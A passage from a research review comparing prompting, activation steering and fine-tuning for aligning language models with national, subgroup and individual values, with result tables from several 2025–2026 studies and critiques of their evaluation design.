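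The examples came from a new set of 45,354 questions about everyday life in 15 countries or regions that share five languages. They cover 52 topics, such as breakfast, greetings, inheritance and mourning, and about half of them name the country. One asks which dessert American families usually have after lunch, with British and Australian desserts as the wrong answers. The questions are about customs, unlike survey questions about values. Gemini wrote the answers while acting as an expert on each country, so the vector reflects how a language model describes Moroccans. The researchers filtered the answers but did not compare them with a survey of Moroccans.

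Bounhar and colleagues compared YaPO with a mean-difference vector and two intermediate methods. SAS averages differences between sparse features without training, and BiPO trains a vector on the ordinary activations. The table shows averages across the five languages, for questions with and without a named country. A language model scored the open-ended answers.

| Vector | Trained | Sparse | Multiple choice | Open-ended (out of 10) |
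|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 27.0% | 4.97 |
| Mean difference (CAA) | No | No | 39.1% | 2.64 |
| SAS | No | Yes | 37.7% | 5.01 |
| BiPO | Yes | No | 30.4% | 5.24 |
| YaPO | Yes | Yes | 42.6% | 5.27 |

YaPO did best on both measures, but it beat mean-difference steering only modestly on multiple choice, and BiPO almost matched it on open-ended answers. Mean-difference steering improved multiple-choice accuracy by 12 points but nearly halved the quality of longer answers. Bounhar and colleagues think adding one coarse direction throughout a long answer suppresses its structure and culturally specific details.

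The unsteered model answered 29.1% of English multiple-choice questions correctly when they didn't name the country and 43.4% when they did. With YaPO, it answered 44.1% correctly without the country's name, so steering helped about as much as naming the country. Doing both raised accuracy to 56.2%, so most of the gap between questions with and without the country's name remained.

The small model scored low without steering, and its gains were uneven. In Arabic, its accuracy with YaPO rose from 36% to 50% for Egypt but only from 12% to 14% for Morocco. The methods differed less on Gemma 2 9B, which the researchers steered only in Arabic. All four scored between 24.9% and 26.5% on multiple choice, compared with 24.1% without steering. On open-ended answers, SAS, the untrained sparse vector, scored higher than YaPO (5.94 versus 5.67). However, the researchers had tuned the steering strength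 only for the untrained methods.

A trained vector combines features of steering and fine-tuning. It is optimised on examples of the desired answers, as in fine-tuning, and can include information that the model did not have before. But the model's weights stay fixed, and an operator can remove the vector at any time, as in steering. A vector like BiPO's is even harder to distinguish from fine-tuning, because adding the same numbers to a layer's output at every position is mathematically equivalent to changing a constant in that layer, which would count as a very small amount of fine-tuning.

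A trained vector is therefore weaker evidence for the selection account than a mean difference is. YaPO's 65,000 adjustable numbers could store many facts about a country, such as what Egyptians eat for breakfast, as well as practice with the multiple-choice format. Bounhar and colleagues don't report testing one country's vector on another country's questions.

### Costs and side effects

Steering can reduce a model's performance on tasks unrelated to values. Dang and colleagues checked this with 1,000 questions from Global-MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The figures are shares of correct answers, averaged over the four target countries.

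| Configuration | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.585 | 0.734 | 0.608 |
| Advanced prompt | 0.598 | 0.719 | 0.562 |
| Vector alone | 0.561 | 0.707 | 0.564 |
| Advanced prompt and vector | 0.575 | 0.700 | 0.536 |
| Advanced prompt and vector extracted with it | 0.567 | 0.704 | 0.530 |

Gemma's fall from 0.608 to 0.530 was the worst result. The prompt alone caused more than half of the drop, so an operator who replaced the vector with a long persona description would still see most of the loss. The models also became less fluent at higher steering strengths, though fluency changed little at 0.2.

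More selective steering may reduce the damage. In *Same Values, Different Languages?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) steered four models toward twelve values that match the Chinese government's official list, including patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. They added mean-difference vectors only at the most responsive layers, and only when the model's activations already pointed sufficiently in the value's direction. On three groups of questions from MMLU, the English test on which Global-MMLU is based, the accuracy of Qwen 3 8B changed by between −0.49 and +0.04 percentage points. The changes may have been small partly because most knowledge questions never triggered the steering.

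The effect depended on which layers were steered. Steering the selected layers raised the same model's support for the twelve values by 1.6 points, while steering every layer lowered it by 5 points and cut a measure of how varied the model's wording was from 0.90 to 0.50. These tests measured support for official values, not closeness to what Chinese people say in surveys, so a higher score isn't necessarily a better match with the population.

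Results are just as sensitive to steering strength. Bounhar and colleagues found that the accuracy of mean-difference and SAS vectors often collapsed above a strength of about 0.5, whereas YaPO's was sometimes highest at 1.5 or 2. A strength chosen in one study is a poor guide for another, because its effect depends on the vector's length and the model. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026) used language vectors to improve cultural knowledge in a 72-billion-parameter model. It tested strengths of 1, 3 and 5, and 1 worked best. Anyone who steers a new model toward a new country has to search for the right strength again, usually with that country's survey data.

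Knowledge tests may also miss the most serious damage. Bounhar and colleagues compared four methods, and all four kept Gemma 2 2B within one percentage point of its usual MMLU accuracy when the vectors came from the multiple-choice questions. But mean-difference steering nearly halved the quality of the model's open-ended answers, which are much closer to what users ask an assistant for.

Sparse methods require an autoencoder trained for the particular model, as well as access to the model's activations. Xu and colleagues could compare their method with sparse steering on only two of their four models because the other two had no official autoencoder. A ministry that adapts a less popular open-weight model might have to train its own autoencoder, which would remove much of steering's cost advantage over fine-tuning.

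## Fine-tuning on local data

How much local fine-tuning shifts a model's values depends heavily on the training data. The term "local fine-tuning" can mean training on survey answers, on dialogues or statements of local norms, or on text in a local language. Each kind of data trains the model to do something different, and only survey answers directly record what people think about topics such as religion or divorce.

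### What the training rewards

Supervised fine-tuning minimises a loss, which is lower the more probable the model makes the desired response. For each word or word fragment in that response, the loss is:

loss = −log *p*(fragment | prompt and earlier fragments)

A survey answer is often a single number or letter, so the training loss depends entirely on which option the model chooses. This should move the model's answers quickly, but where they end up depends on how the trainer turns survey responses into training examples. Suppose 60% of a country's respondents agree with a statement and 40% disagree. If every respondent's answer is an example, the average loss is lowest when the model gives "agree" a probability of 60%. If the trainer keeps only the most common answer, the loss is lowest at 100%, and the model's answers no longer reflect the 40% who disagree.

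The loss on a survey answer also doesn't reflect the reasons behind it. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, a participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The Singaporean was concerned with accuracy, and the Chinese participant with public safety and social order. Their answers alone would give a model the same training signal, although the two might disagree about another case.

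Dialogues and written advice contain reasons, but little of their text expresses values. In a 200-word reply, perhaps a few words express a preference for duty over independence, while grammar, subject and style largely determine the rest. The loss counts every token equally, so a model can reduce it a great deal by copying how the replies are written. The source of the text also matters. CulturePark, one of the datasets used in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, consists of conversations in which a language model plays members of different cultures. Fine-tuning on them teaches a model to reproduce another model's portrayal of Koreans, for example, including any stereotypes.

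Some trainers use replies that people rated highly, so the data again reflects real judgements, but people often prefer a reply for reasons other than its values. The same paper examined conversations about values or controversial topics in PRISM, a collection in which people chose between model replies. Only 11.4% of the users' comments gave agreement with their values as a reason for their choice, compared with 55.7% for helpfulness and 29.5% for factual accuracy. The share was 10.4% even where the two replies expressed the most different values. A model trained to produce the preferred replies would mostly learn to be helpful and accurate.

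Reinforcement learning on cultural norms has no fixed response to copy. The model writes its own replies, a judge scores how well each one respects a norm, and training maximises:

average reward − *β* · KL(new model ‖ original model)

The second term penalises the model for drifting far from where it started. Training rewards whatever the judge checks. If the judge checks only that a guest in India does not pass the salt with the left hand, the model can get the top score without changing how it answers questions about divorce. Training can also reinforce only those replies that the model already produces sometimes.

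Training on local-language text, such as Hindi, rewards a model only for predicting the next word, so values matter only where they help with the prediction, as they might in a story about a daughter who turns down a job abroad. Translated text may not contain local values even there, since American advice about a quarrel with one's parents is still American after translation. Agarwal and colleagues found that the developers of Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra, three models for Indian users, had machine-translated English instruction data into Hindi or other Indian languages and added little native text, such as 6,000 Hindi wikiHow articles. This training would probably improve a model's Hindi much more than its match with Indian opinion.

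### Predicting the answers of Singapore's subgroups

Training on survey answers has produced some of the clearest gains. In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the World Values Survey's Singaporean sample to test whether models could predict the most common answer in a demographic subgroup. GPT-4.1 correctly predicted 57.4% of the answers without fine-tuning. Training other models on numerical survey answers raised their accuracy on subgroups absent from the training data by an average of 17.4%.

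The dataset comes from 2,012 respondents and 214 questions. One prompt, for example, tells the model that it is a typical Singaporean who is Chinese and Buddhist, and asks it to rate how justifiable homosexuality is from 1 to 10. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* divides the more than 20,000 samples into a training set of 10,177 from 48 subgroups and a test set of 10,700 from 50 others, whose combinations of traits did not appear in training.

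The test held out subgroups but must have reused every training question, since fifty subgroups times 214 questions is exactly 10,700. A model could therefore have improved by memorising the usual Singaporean answer to each question, without learning how Buddhists differ from Christians. A good baseline would ignore the subgroup and always give the most common national answer. If this baseline did nearly as well as the fine-tuned models, fine-tuning would have taught them little about subgroups, though still something about Singapore.

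The gains partly carried over to open-ended replies, which is better evidence that the models learned more than which number to print. But survey training could help only so much with these replies, because people's answers to abstract questions poorly predict what they favour in a concrete situation. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* tested this on 924 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. All of them completed a questionnaire on general values, and about 500 also ranked the values that should guide an answer to situations such as a family conflict. When a person put one value above another in the questionnaire, their ranking in the concrete situation agreed about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even if a model reproduced a person's questionnaire answers perfectly, those answers would therefore give little information about how that person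 would weigh the same values in practice.

Before fine-tuning, the models in Tan and colleagues' study were better at emulating young, male, Chinese and Christian Singaporeans than others. Fine-tuning raised average performance but widened the gaps between subgroups on measures that account for how far off an answer is. A ministry that looked only at the average would conclude that the training had succeeded, even though some minorities had fallen further behind the groups the models already represented well.

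### Correcting a model's worst answers

A stricter test leaves the evaluation question out of the training data. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) used one question for all evaluation, the importance of God on a scale from 1 to 10, and trained on questions unrelated to religion. They defined 63 personas by country (China, Slovakia or the United States), sex, age and education. They asked each model the question 100 times per persona, then calculated the Wasserstein distance between its answers and those of real respondents with the same traits. Dividing by 9, the largest possible distance, gives a score between 0 and 1.

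Two models were fine-tuned, each on the five personas it had matched worst. Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters, was trained on 1,180 examples from five American personas. Alibaba's Qwen3 4B was trained on 1,003 examples from five Chinese personas. Each example paired a persona and a question about politics, economics or family life with the most common answer in that persona's group.

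The researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights *W* fixed and learns a small correction to them:

*W′* = *W* + (*α*/*r*) · *BA*

*B* is a tall, narrow matrix, *A* is a short, wide one, and the rank *r* is their shared inner dimension. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million numbers. At the study's rank of 16, *B* and *A* together would have 131,072, less than 1% as many. Training took under 15 minutes on one GPU.

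The table shows the average change in distance from the survey, where a negative number means that the model moved closer.

| Personas | Bielik, trained on American answers | Qwen, trained on Chinese answers |
|---|---|---|
| The five used in training | −16.8% | +13.9% |
| Other Americans | +6.3% | −13.5% |
| Other Chinese | +50.2% | +27.6% |
| Slovaks | −10.4% | +1.6% |

Bielik moved closer to all five of its target American personas on a question it had not been trained on. Czolgowski and Iyasele take this as evidence that it learned patterns in how such Americans answer surveys. But the other twelve American personas provide a test of that explanation, and Bielik's match with six of them got worse. Training on American answers reduced the average distance by about 0.011 across all 17 American personas and by 0.032 across the Slovak ones, almost three times as much.

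This works as a wrong-country control, and it suggests that Bielik mainly learned to give higher numbers regardless of persona. Higher numbers bring it closer to Americans (whose average answer is 6.7) and Slovaks (6.4), but further from the Chinese (2.8). Czolgowski and Iyasele also conclude that the correction shifted answers globally. After training, Bielik's five worst personas were all older Chinese people, and its distance from Chinese men over 65 with little education had risen by 251%.

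The improvement requires little cultural learning. Fine-tuning reduced Bielik's average distance across its five targets from 0.342 to 0.284. Google's Gemma 3 12B, which the researchers did not fine-tune, had a similar average distance from Americans, 0.293, even though it answered 7 for nearly every persona.

Training on the most common answers may have limited the gains. The most common American answer to the question about God is 10, given by 39% of respondents. Had the question been in the training set, a model that learned this answer perfectly would have scored about 0.37, since the average American is 3.3 points away from 10. That is worse than Bielik's average of 0.288 for Americans before any training. Training on individual respondents' answers instead would have rewarded the model for reproducing the disagreement that the distance measures.

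Qwen moved away from four of its five targets and toward Americans, although it was trained only on Chinese answers. Czolgowski and Iyasele suggest that the model was too small to absorb the data, or that its earlier post-training had made it less likely to play down religion. The two models differ in size, developer and target country, so the study cannot separate these explanations. The prompts also named a persona both before and after training, so the results measure how much fine-tuning improves role-play. The models' value defaults may have changed more or less.

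### Six Indian models

Most people who use a locally adapted model will use a released one, and the developers of these models had many aims besides matching survey answers. Agarwal and colleagues compared six released models built for Indian users (Sarvam-M, Nanda, Krutrim-2, Airavata, Aryabhatta and Gajendra) with six global models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma.

They first placed the models on the Inglehart–Welzel map, using ten wordings of the instruction and ten replies to each. When the prompt did not name a country, the United States was closer to India than any of the Indian models was. Some matched India on only one axis. Aryabhatta was about as traditional as Indian respondents but closer to Western countries on self-expression, and Gajendra was the reverse. Sarvam-M was the closest of the Indian models overall, but the Mistral model its developers had built it from was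 closer still.

The researchers then used 94 questions from GlobalOpinionQA on which Indian and American opinion differ substantially. They measured which country a model leaned toward by subtracting its similarity to Americans from its similarity to Indians, and dividing by the room available on that question:

tilt = (similarity to Indians − similarity to Americans) / (1 − similarity between Indians and Americans)

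Tilt ranges from −1 (fully American) to 1 (fully Indian). Without a cultural prompt, no model leaned significantly toward India. Sarvam-M had a tilt of about −0.22, further toward the United States than the model it was fine-tuned from, while Airavata, Aryabhatta and Gajendra were close to zero.

For four of the Indian models, the study also tested the global model each was built from, here called its parent. The table shows each parent's result followed by the Indian model's. The last column shows the share of 46 multiple-choice questions about Indian customs that each model answered correctly. Guessing would score 25%.

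| Parent → Indian model | Similarity to Indian opinion | Similarity to American opinion | Knowledge of India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B → Airavata | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.51 → 0.59 | 57% → 52% |
| Llama 2 7B → Gajendra | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.51 → 0.61 | 57% → 45% |
| Gemma 7B → Aryabhatta | 0.23 → 0.59 | 0.34 → 0.57 | 50% → 53% |
| Mistral 3.1 24B → Sarvam-M | 0.33 → 0.44 | 0.43 → 0.55 | 81% → 79% |

The four Indian models that were compared with their parent models all matched Indian opinion better than the parents did, Aryabhatta by a large margin. Four of the six Indian models, including Nanda, were also closer to Indian opinion than Americans are, scoring 0.54 to 0.61 compared with 0.48 for Americans. An American is a better stand-in for an Indian than any Indian model on the map, but not on these questions.

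However, the Indian models' match with American opinion improved too. The difference between their similarity to Indian opinion and their similarity to American opinion changed by 0.04 or less for three of the pairs. Aryabhatta's changed by 0.13, from a lean toward the United States to roughly neutral. The questions were chosen because Indians and Americans disagree on them, so training that taught the models what Indians think should have moved them toward Indian opinion and away from American opinion.

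Less confident answers would produce the same pattern. On the question about military rule, a model that put all its probability on "very bad" would have a similarity of about 0.19 to Indians and 0.54 to Americans. Spreading the probability evenly over all five options, including refusal, would raise its similarity to Indians to about 0.86 and leave its similarity to Americans at 0.54. Airavata's results fit this explanation well, because its similarity to both populations stayed at 0.58 or 0.59 whether the prompt named India, used Hindi or did neither, as it would if its answers hardly depended on the input.

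The parent comparison has another weakness. The developers often fine-tuned a base model that could not yet follow instructions, but Agarwal and colleagues compared the result with the parent company's instruction-tuned version. They argue that this is fair for knowledge, because instruction tuning adds few facts. It is less fair for values, because Bhatia and colleagues found that instruction tuning can change a model's stances considerably. Some of the difference between Gemma and Aryabhatta may therefore come from what Google did to Gemma after pretraining.

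Prompting moved the Indian models' opinions very little. The researchers tried telling the models to answer as an average person in the country, translating the question into Hindi, and translating both the question and the instructions. Compared with asking the question as written, these changed the Indian models' average tilt by 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06 respectively, on the scale from −1 to 1. On the map, naming India moved the global models about 20% closer to it and the Indian models only 6%. Asking in Hindi moved the Indian models 18% closer, but by moving them toward the United States, which lies in roughly the same direction.

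Agarwal and colleagues suggest that regional training made the models more rigid. The models started far from India and stayed there when prompted, whereas a model with a strong Indian character should start close and have little need of the prompt. Fine-tuning on a small, translated dataset may simply have left them worse at following any instruction about whom to imitate.

### Knowing a custom and sharing a value

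The last column of the table shows that a model's knowledge of India and its similarity to Indian opinion can change in opposite directions. Gajendra's score on questions about Indian customs fell by 12 percentage points, while its similarity to Indian opinion rose by 0.14. Among the parent models, Mistral scored highest on knowledge of India but matched Indian opinion less closely than Llama 2 did. A model can correctly name the god Hindus worship in the form of a monkey and still answer a question about military rule as an American would.

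This happens because fine-tuning on cultural knowledge rewards a model only for learning facts. A question about customs has one correct answer, whoever is asking, so the model can learn it as a fact. To answer a question about values, the model has to take a side, and learning that most people in a country hold a view doesn't give it a reason to adopt that view.

If training on one country's customs improves a model's answers about other countries, the model has probably learned something general, such as how cultural multiple-choice questions work or not to assume an American setting. That would be useful, but it would not show that the model had acquired the first country's values, let alone those of the others. Bielik's improvement on Slovaks is even simpler to explain, because Slovaks and Americans happen to give similar average answers about God.

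The Indian models were no better at applying cultural knowledge. Agarwal and colleagues gave them short scenes about etiquette in India and asked whether the behaviour was acceptable. The six models averaged 38.6% correct, compared with 33% for guessing. Sarvam-M scored 35%, while its parent, Mistral, scored 61%. In one scene, a guest passes the salt using only her left hand, which many Indians consider disrespectful. Mistral classed this as unacceptable, but Sarvam-M consistently classed it as acceptable.

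Sarvam-M's score rose to 64% when the question stated the relevant norm without naming India. The model could still apply a rule about left hands when given one, but fine-tuning seems to have weakened the link between the word "India" and that rule. Methods that rely on naming the country may therefore work less well on a regional model than on the global model it replaced.

### What the models suggested to Indian writers

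Multiple-choice tests give little evidence of how a model affects people who use it for ordinary tasks. Agarwal and colleagues therefore asked 115 Indian participants to write about their favourite festival, food and public figure, and to write an email asking their boss for a holiday. Twenty-four wrote without help, and the others saw suggestions as they typed. GPT-4o made the suggestions for 36 people, Sarvam-M for 29, and Sarvam-M with an instruction that it was helping an Indian user for 26.

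The researchers converted each essay into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how similar the assisted essays were to the unassisted ones on the same topic. The average similarity was 0.559 with GPT-4o, 0.575 with Sarvam-M and 0.578 with Sarvam-M and the instruction. The Indian model's advantage was statistically significant but very small, and the instruction added almost nothing. The similarity of the unassisted essays to one another would be a useful upper limit. If that were 0.59, for example, the loss in similarity with Sarvam-M would be about half the loss with GPT-4o.

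For foods and public figures, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian. They included pizza, sushi and Oprah Winfrey. But for festivals, it usually suggested Diwali, while GPT-4o suggested Christmas. When one participant chose Indian Independence Day, Sarvam-M proposed celebrating with a barbecue, as Americans do on the Fourth of July.

Telling Sarvam-M that the user was Indian made all of its first suggestions Indian, a much larger effect than the prompt had on its survey answers. The model could evidently list Indian foods and festivals, but it still described them as an outsider would, with "spices that tell a story" and festivals full of lights and laughter. Neither the prompt nor the regional training made it write about them as the Indian participants did on their own.

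### Different training data on the same model

The Indian models are small and their developers used different data, so comparing them cannot show which kind of training works best. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* was more systematic. It compared nine general models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with five regional models from Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and with versions of Qwen3.5 27B that the researchers fine-tuned themselves. This fine-tuning also used LoRA, with a separate run for each combination of country and dataset.

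| Training data | Source of the desired answers | Examples per country |
|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | Most common answer in the country | 222–258 |
| GlobalOpinionQA | Most common answer in the country | 271–891 |
| CultureLLM | Survey questions expanded by rewording | 980–1,000 |
| CulturePark | Simulated interactions between cultures | 626–719 |
| CAReDiO | Synthetic answers refined to be typical and distinctive | 936–2,060 |
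| CARE | Model replies that people rated 8 to 10 | 1,053–1,293 |

This gave 22 fine-tuned models, since CARE covered only China and Japan. The researchers compared the models' answers to Schwartz's and Hofstede's questionnaires with those of all 924 participants. They also compared answers to open-ended questions about concrete situations, which roughly 500 of the participants had answered. The questionnaires differed from the surveys used in training, so memorising answers to those surveys would not have helped much. The open-ended questions were less clearly separate from the training data, because the researchers drew some of the candidate questions from CAReDiO, a training dataset.

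Without a role, the models matched the participants poorly. Telling a model to answer as a member of the culture improved the match on Schwartz's questionnaire for general, regional and fine-tuned models, but all of them were still clearly further from the full group than random samples of its members were. This agrees with Agarwal and colleagues' main result that regional training did not bring models close to the local population, and extends it to newer, mostly larger models and four other countries.

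The studies differ on prompting, which helped the regional models in this study but barely affected the Indian models. The newer models may follow such instructions better. Except for Singapore, the analysis compared English answers from models without a role to local-language answers from models with one, so some of the improvement may come from the language. Earlier studies, however, found language to be a weaker cue than naming the culture.

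The fine-tuned models still benefited from the prompt, which suggests that much of the shift depended on it. If training on Japanese data had made a Japanese character the model's default, telling it to answer as a Japanese person should have changed little. The training runs were short, with at most about 2,000 examples, so this may not be true of a larger programme.

The participants had also answered the questionnaires a second time, giving the values they believed most people in their culture hold. In nearly every culture, the role-playing models came closer to these beliefs than to the participants' personal values. The models also matched adults under 45 better than older ones, much as Tan and colleagues' models skewed towards young Singaporeans. Models can easily learn a country's reputation from text about it, and the participants' answers suggest that even its members partly misjudge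 one another. Fine-tuning on dialogues written by language models is likely to reinforce that reputation, whereas individual survey answers at least record what people say about themselves.

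## Prompting, steering and fine-tuning compared on the same model

Separate studies of prompting, steering and fine-tuning don't show which method works best, because they used different models, countries and question formats.

A fair comparison gives every method the same starting model, target and information. A prompt that lists a country's survey averages, for example, has an advantage over a vector built from texts that mention no country. The researchers also can't test the methods on questions they used to train or adjust them. Each method needs a similar amount of tuning, because a vector tried at one layer and one strength, like the steering baseline in DISCA's table, is at a disadvantage against a prompt revised ten times.

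None of the experiments described so far meets all of these conditions, and none compares a prompt, a steering vector and fine-tuning on the same model with the same target. Two other studies come closer. One compares prompting with fine-tuning for 18 countries, and the other compares all three methods, but for individuals rather than countries.

### Training a model on its own prompted answers

Xu, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B without any human answers. Their method, CultureSPA, starts from 260 World Values Survey questions on 13 topics. The model used these as examples to write about 1,000 new questions per topic, and 12,847 questions in total remained after filtering. It then answered every question 19 times, once with no culture named and once as a person from each of 18 countries.

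Only the answers that changed when the prompt named a culture became training data. Suppose the model called religion "not very important" by default but "very important" when answering as a Kenyan. The question and the Kenyan answer would then form one training example. This produced 62,127 examples, which means about 27% of the answers had changed. The fewest answers changed for the United States, as one would expect of a model whose default answers are already close to American ones.

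The researchers fine-tuned the model on these examples with LoRA and tested it on the survey's own questions. They scored the match between its answers and the most common answers in each country:

score = 100 × (1 − distance / largest possible distance)

The distance is Euclidean, as on the map, but is calculated over all the questions instead of two axes. Because 100 minus the score is proportional to the distance, the scores can be converted into gap closure. The table shows averages over the 18 countries, with gap closure in brackets.

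| Prompt | Llama 3 8B | After CultureSPA |
|---|---|---|
| No culture named | 62.29 | – |
| Culture named | 66.22 (10%) | 67.29 (13%) |
| Culture named, with its relation to other cultures | 67.50 (14%) | 67.77 (15%) |
| Culture named, with five survey answers | 67.33 (13%) | 68.45 (16%) |
| All of these | 67.66 (14%) | 69.11 (18%) |

Most of the gain came from naming the culture, which raised the score by 3.93 points; fine-tuning added another 1.07. With the second prompt, which also has the model consider how the culture relates to others, the original model scored slightly higher than the fine-tuned model did with the simple prompt. When the researchers also used this longer prompt to produce the training answers, the fine-tuned model scored 68.01 with the simple prompt. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have provided some of the longer prompt's benefit when only the simple one was used.

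Combining fine-tuning with survey answers gave the best score, though their separate gains only partly added up. For each test question, the prompts in the last two rows included the country's real answers to the five most similar questions on the same topic. Fine-tuning helped more on Mistral 7B, where it raised the score from 61.7 to 65.6 when the prompt named the culture.

A control run by Xu and colleagues suggests that the model didn't improve just by practising the survey's format. They trained it on the same number of answers as before, but chose ones that had not changed when the prompt named a culture. This improved the match with a few countries, such as Canada and Britain, but made it considerably worse for Asian and African ones. Training on random answers gave results in between. The format was the same in all three cases, so the difference came from which answers the model had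 learned.

Xu and colleagues also compared joint training, in which one model learns from all 18 cultures, with single-culture training, which produces 18 separate models. Using all the data, joint training scored 67.29 and single-culture training 66.75. Since the original model scored 66.22 with the same prompt, about half of the improvement from joint training depended on other countries' data. The researchers suggest that training on several cultures teaches a model how they differ. The number of examples can't be the only reason for joint training's advantage. A fifth of the joint data was about 12,400 examples, over three times as many as the average single-culture model had in total, but a joint model trained on that fifth scored only 65.52.

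The fine-tuned model also reproduced the similarities between countries more accurately. In the survey, the 18 countries form two broad groups, one containing North America, Western Europe and Oceania and the other containing the rest. The correlation between the model's pattern of similarities and the survey's was 0.87 with the simple prompt and 0.92 after fine-tuning on answers from the longer prompt. Fine-tuning had small side effects, with accuracy on school mathematics problems falling from 79.3% to 77.9% and the score for following instructions rising from 67.8 to 69.1.

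All of these scores for the fine-tuned model come from prompts that named the culture, and every training example named one too. CultureSPA therefore shows that fine-tuning can improve a model's answers when the prompt names a culture, but not that it can change the answers when no culture is named.

### Three methods on the same value conflicts

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, compared all three methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B. The targets were the value profiles of individual Americans. A sample of 959 people completed a questionnaire based on a 19-value version of Schwartz's theory of values, and the researchers selected 152 profiles that differed as much as possible.

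They also had language models write 1,501 requests for advice in which two values conflict. In one, a person has won a six-month, fully funded residency to document street vendors, but three older neighbours rely on this person to deliver medicine, and a sister with newborn twins needs help at night. Taking the residency would express achievement and self-direction, while staying would express caring and dependability.

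For each request, a classifier rated how relevant each value was, as 0, 0.5 or 1. Multiplying this rating by the value's importance to the person gave a score, and the two values with the highest scores became the target for every method:

score = importance to the person × relevance to the request

The targeted prompt named and defined these two values, and also named up to two relevant values that mattered less to the person than average. Steering added one vector for each target value at middle layers of the model. Fine-tuning used LoRA with preference optimisation. The researchers trained a separate set of added weights for each of the 19 values and combined the two sets that each request needed. Steering and fine-tuning drew on the same scenarios, with about 137 pairs per value. The final test used 132 scenarios kept out of training and tuning.

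GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each response expressed each value. The main measure is the rank correlation between these ratings and the person's priorities, over the values relevant to the request. Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence measures the mismatch in how much weight the values receive, so lower is better. GPT-4o rated the reasoning from 1 to 5.

| Method | Llama: correlation | Llama: JS divergence | Llama: reasoning | Qwen: correlation | Qwen: JS divergence | Qwen: reasoning |
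|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.131 | 0.176 | 4.00 | 0.096 | 0.185 | 4.07 |
| Demographic prompt | 0.133 | 0.172 | 3.95 | 0.083 | 0.187 | 4.01 |
| Prompt with all 19 values | 0.292 | 0.152 | 3.64 | 0.399 | 0.146 | 2.90 |
| Targeted prompt | 0.372 | 0.141 | 3.81 | 0.541 | 0.128 | 3.49 |
| Steering | 0.336 | 0.151 | 3.46 | 0.343 | 0.153 | 3.24 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.377 | 0.139 | 3.70 | 0.249 | 0.163 | 3.98 |
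| Targeted prompt and steering | 0.478 | 0.133 | 3.16 | 0.543 | 0.133 | 2.74 |
| Targeted prompt and fine-tuning | 0.522 | 0.126 | 3.41 | 0.593 | 0.124 | 3.30 |

Prompting and fine-tuning were about equally effective on Llama, and steering was slightly less effective. On Qwen, prompting was by far the most effective method and fine-tuning the least. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suggest that Qwen may respond better to explicit instructions, which would leave less for the other methods to add. They also tuned steering less carefully for Qwen than for Llama, so the Qwen result may understate how well steering can work.

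Fine-tuning combined with the prompt gave the best match on both models. Fine-tuning added 0.150 to the prompt's correlation on Llama but only 0.052 on Qwen, where steering added almost nothing. A prompt and a change to the model therefore don't always substitute for each other, even when both target the same two values. Combining them may strengthen the same effect, or each may affect something the other doesn't.

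The single-method comparison isn't entirely even. The prompt included a list of the person's low-priority values, which the other methods didn't receive directly. When the researchers removed this list in a smaller test on Llama, the prompt's correlation fell from 0.363 to 0.295, lower than either steering or fine-tuning alone achieved in the main test. Fine-tuning also had better data than steering. Short example responses made the fine-tuned model's advice too brief, so the researchers had GPT-4o expand them, but steering used the short versions.

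Telling the model a person's age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation had no clear effect. Describing all 19 values worked less well than naming the few that mattered for the request. Both results resemble findings from work on countries, where naming the country sometimes has little effect. Both patterns also appeared on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which the researchers could only prompt. Its correlation was 0.064 by default, 0.067 with demographics, 0.214 with the full profile and 0.354 with the targeted prompt.

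Stronger personalisation generally came with lower reasoning scores, but the automatic judge probably exaggerated the loss. In a separate study, 52 people rated some of Llama's responses. Their average rating fell from 4.10 without personalisation to 3.88 with the targeted prompt and fine-tuning, while the judge's fell from 3.97 to 3.41 on the same responses.

Human readers also noticed a smaller change in values than one might expect from the correlations. The targeted prompt nearly tripled Llama's correlation, but people's ratings of how strongly the response expressed the two target values rose only from 4.44 to 4.62 on a six-point scale. The unprompted responses already expressed these values fairly strongly, and readers can find it hard to tell which of several values a piece of advice favours.

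The methods worked better for some people than for others. With the prompt and fine-tuning, Llama's correlation was 0.61 for people who put protecting nature first and 0.41 for those who put dominance first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh attribute such differences to the model's default, which favours caution and concern for others. A country whose people place more weight on status than the default does could be similarly hard to match. The study isn't enough to confirm this, because it scored each response against one person, while a national target is a distribution of many people's answers. All 152 people were also American, and American values are close to most models' defaults.

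### Where steering keeps up with prompting

Comparisons outside cultural values mostly favour prompting over steering. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested both on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Its benchmark, SteerEval, covers personality, sentiment and language features at three levels of detail. For example, the model should express autonomy at the broadest level, do so by describing choices as its own at the next, and use the word "self-authored" at the most detailed. Each method's score, from 0 to 4, combines how well the response expresses the target, how well it follows the user's request and how fluent it is.

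On Gemma 2 9B, a plain prompt scored 3.10 overall, compared with 2.56 for the best trained vector, 1.98 for a mean-difference vector and 0.81 for no steering. Most of the difference came from the detailed targets. At the broadest level, the plain prompt averaged 2.96 across the three domains and the mean-difference vector averaged 3.00. At the most detailed level, the prompt scored 3.12 and the mean-difference vector 0.09. The other two models followed the same pattern, with the vector at most 0.17 points behind the plain prompt on broad targets. Adding three examples to the prompt widened its lead on those models.

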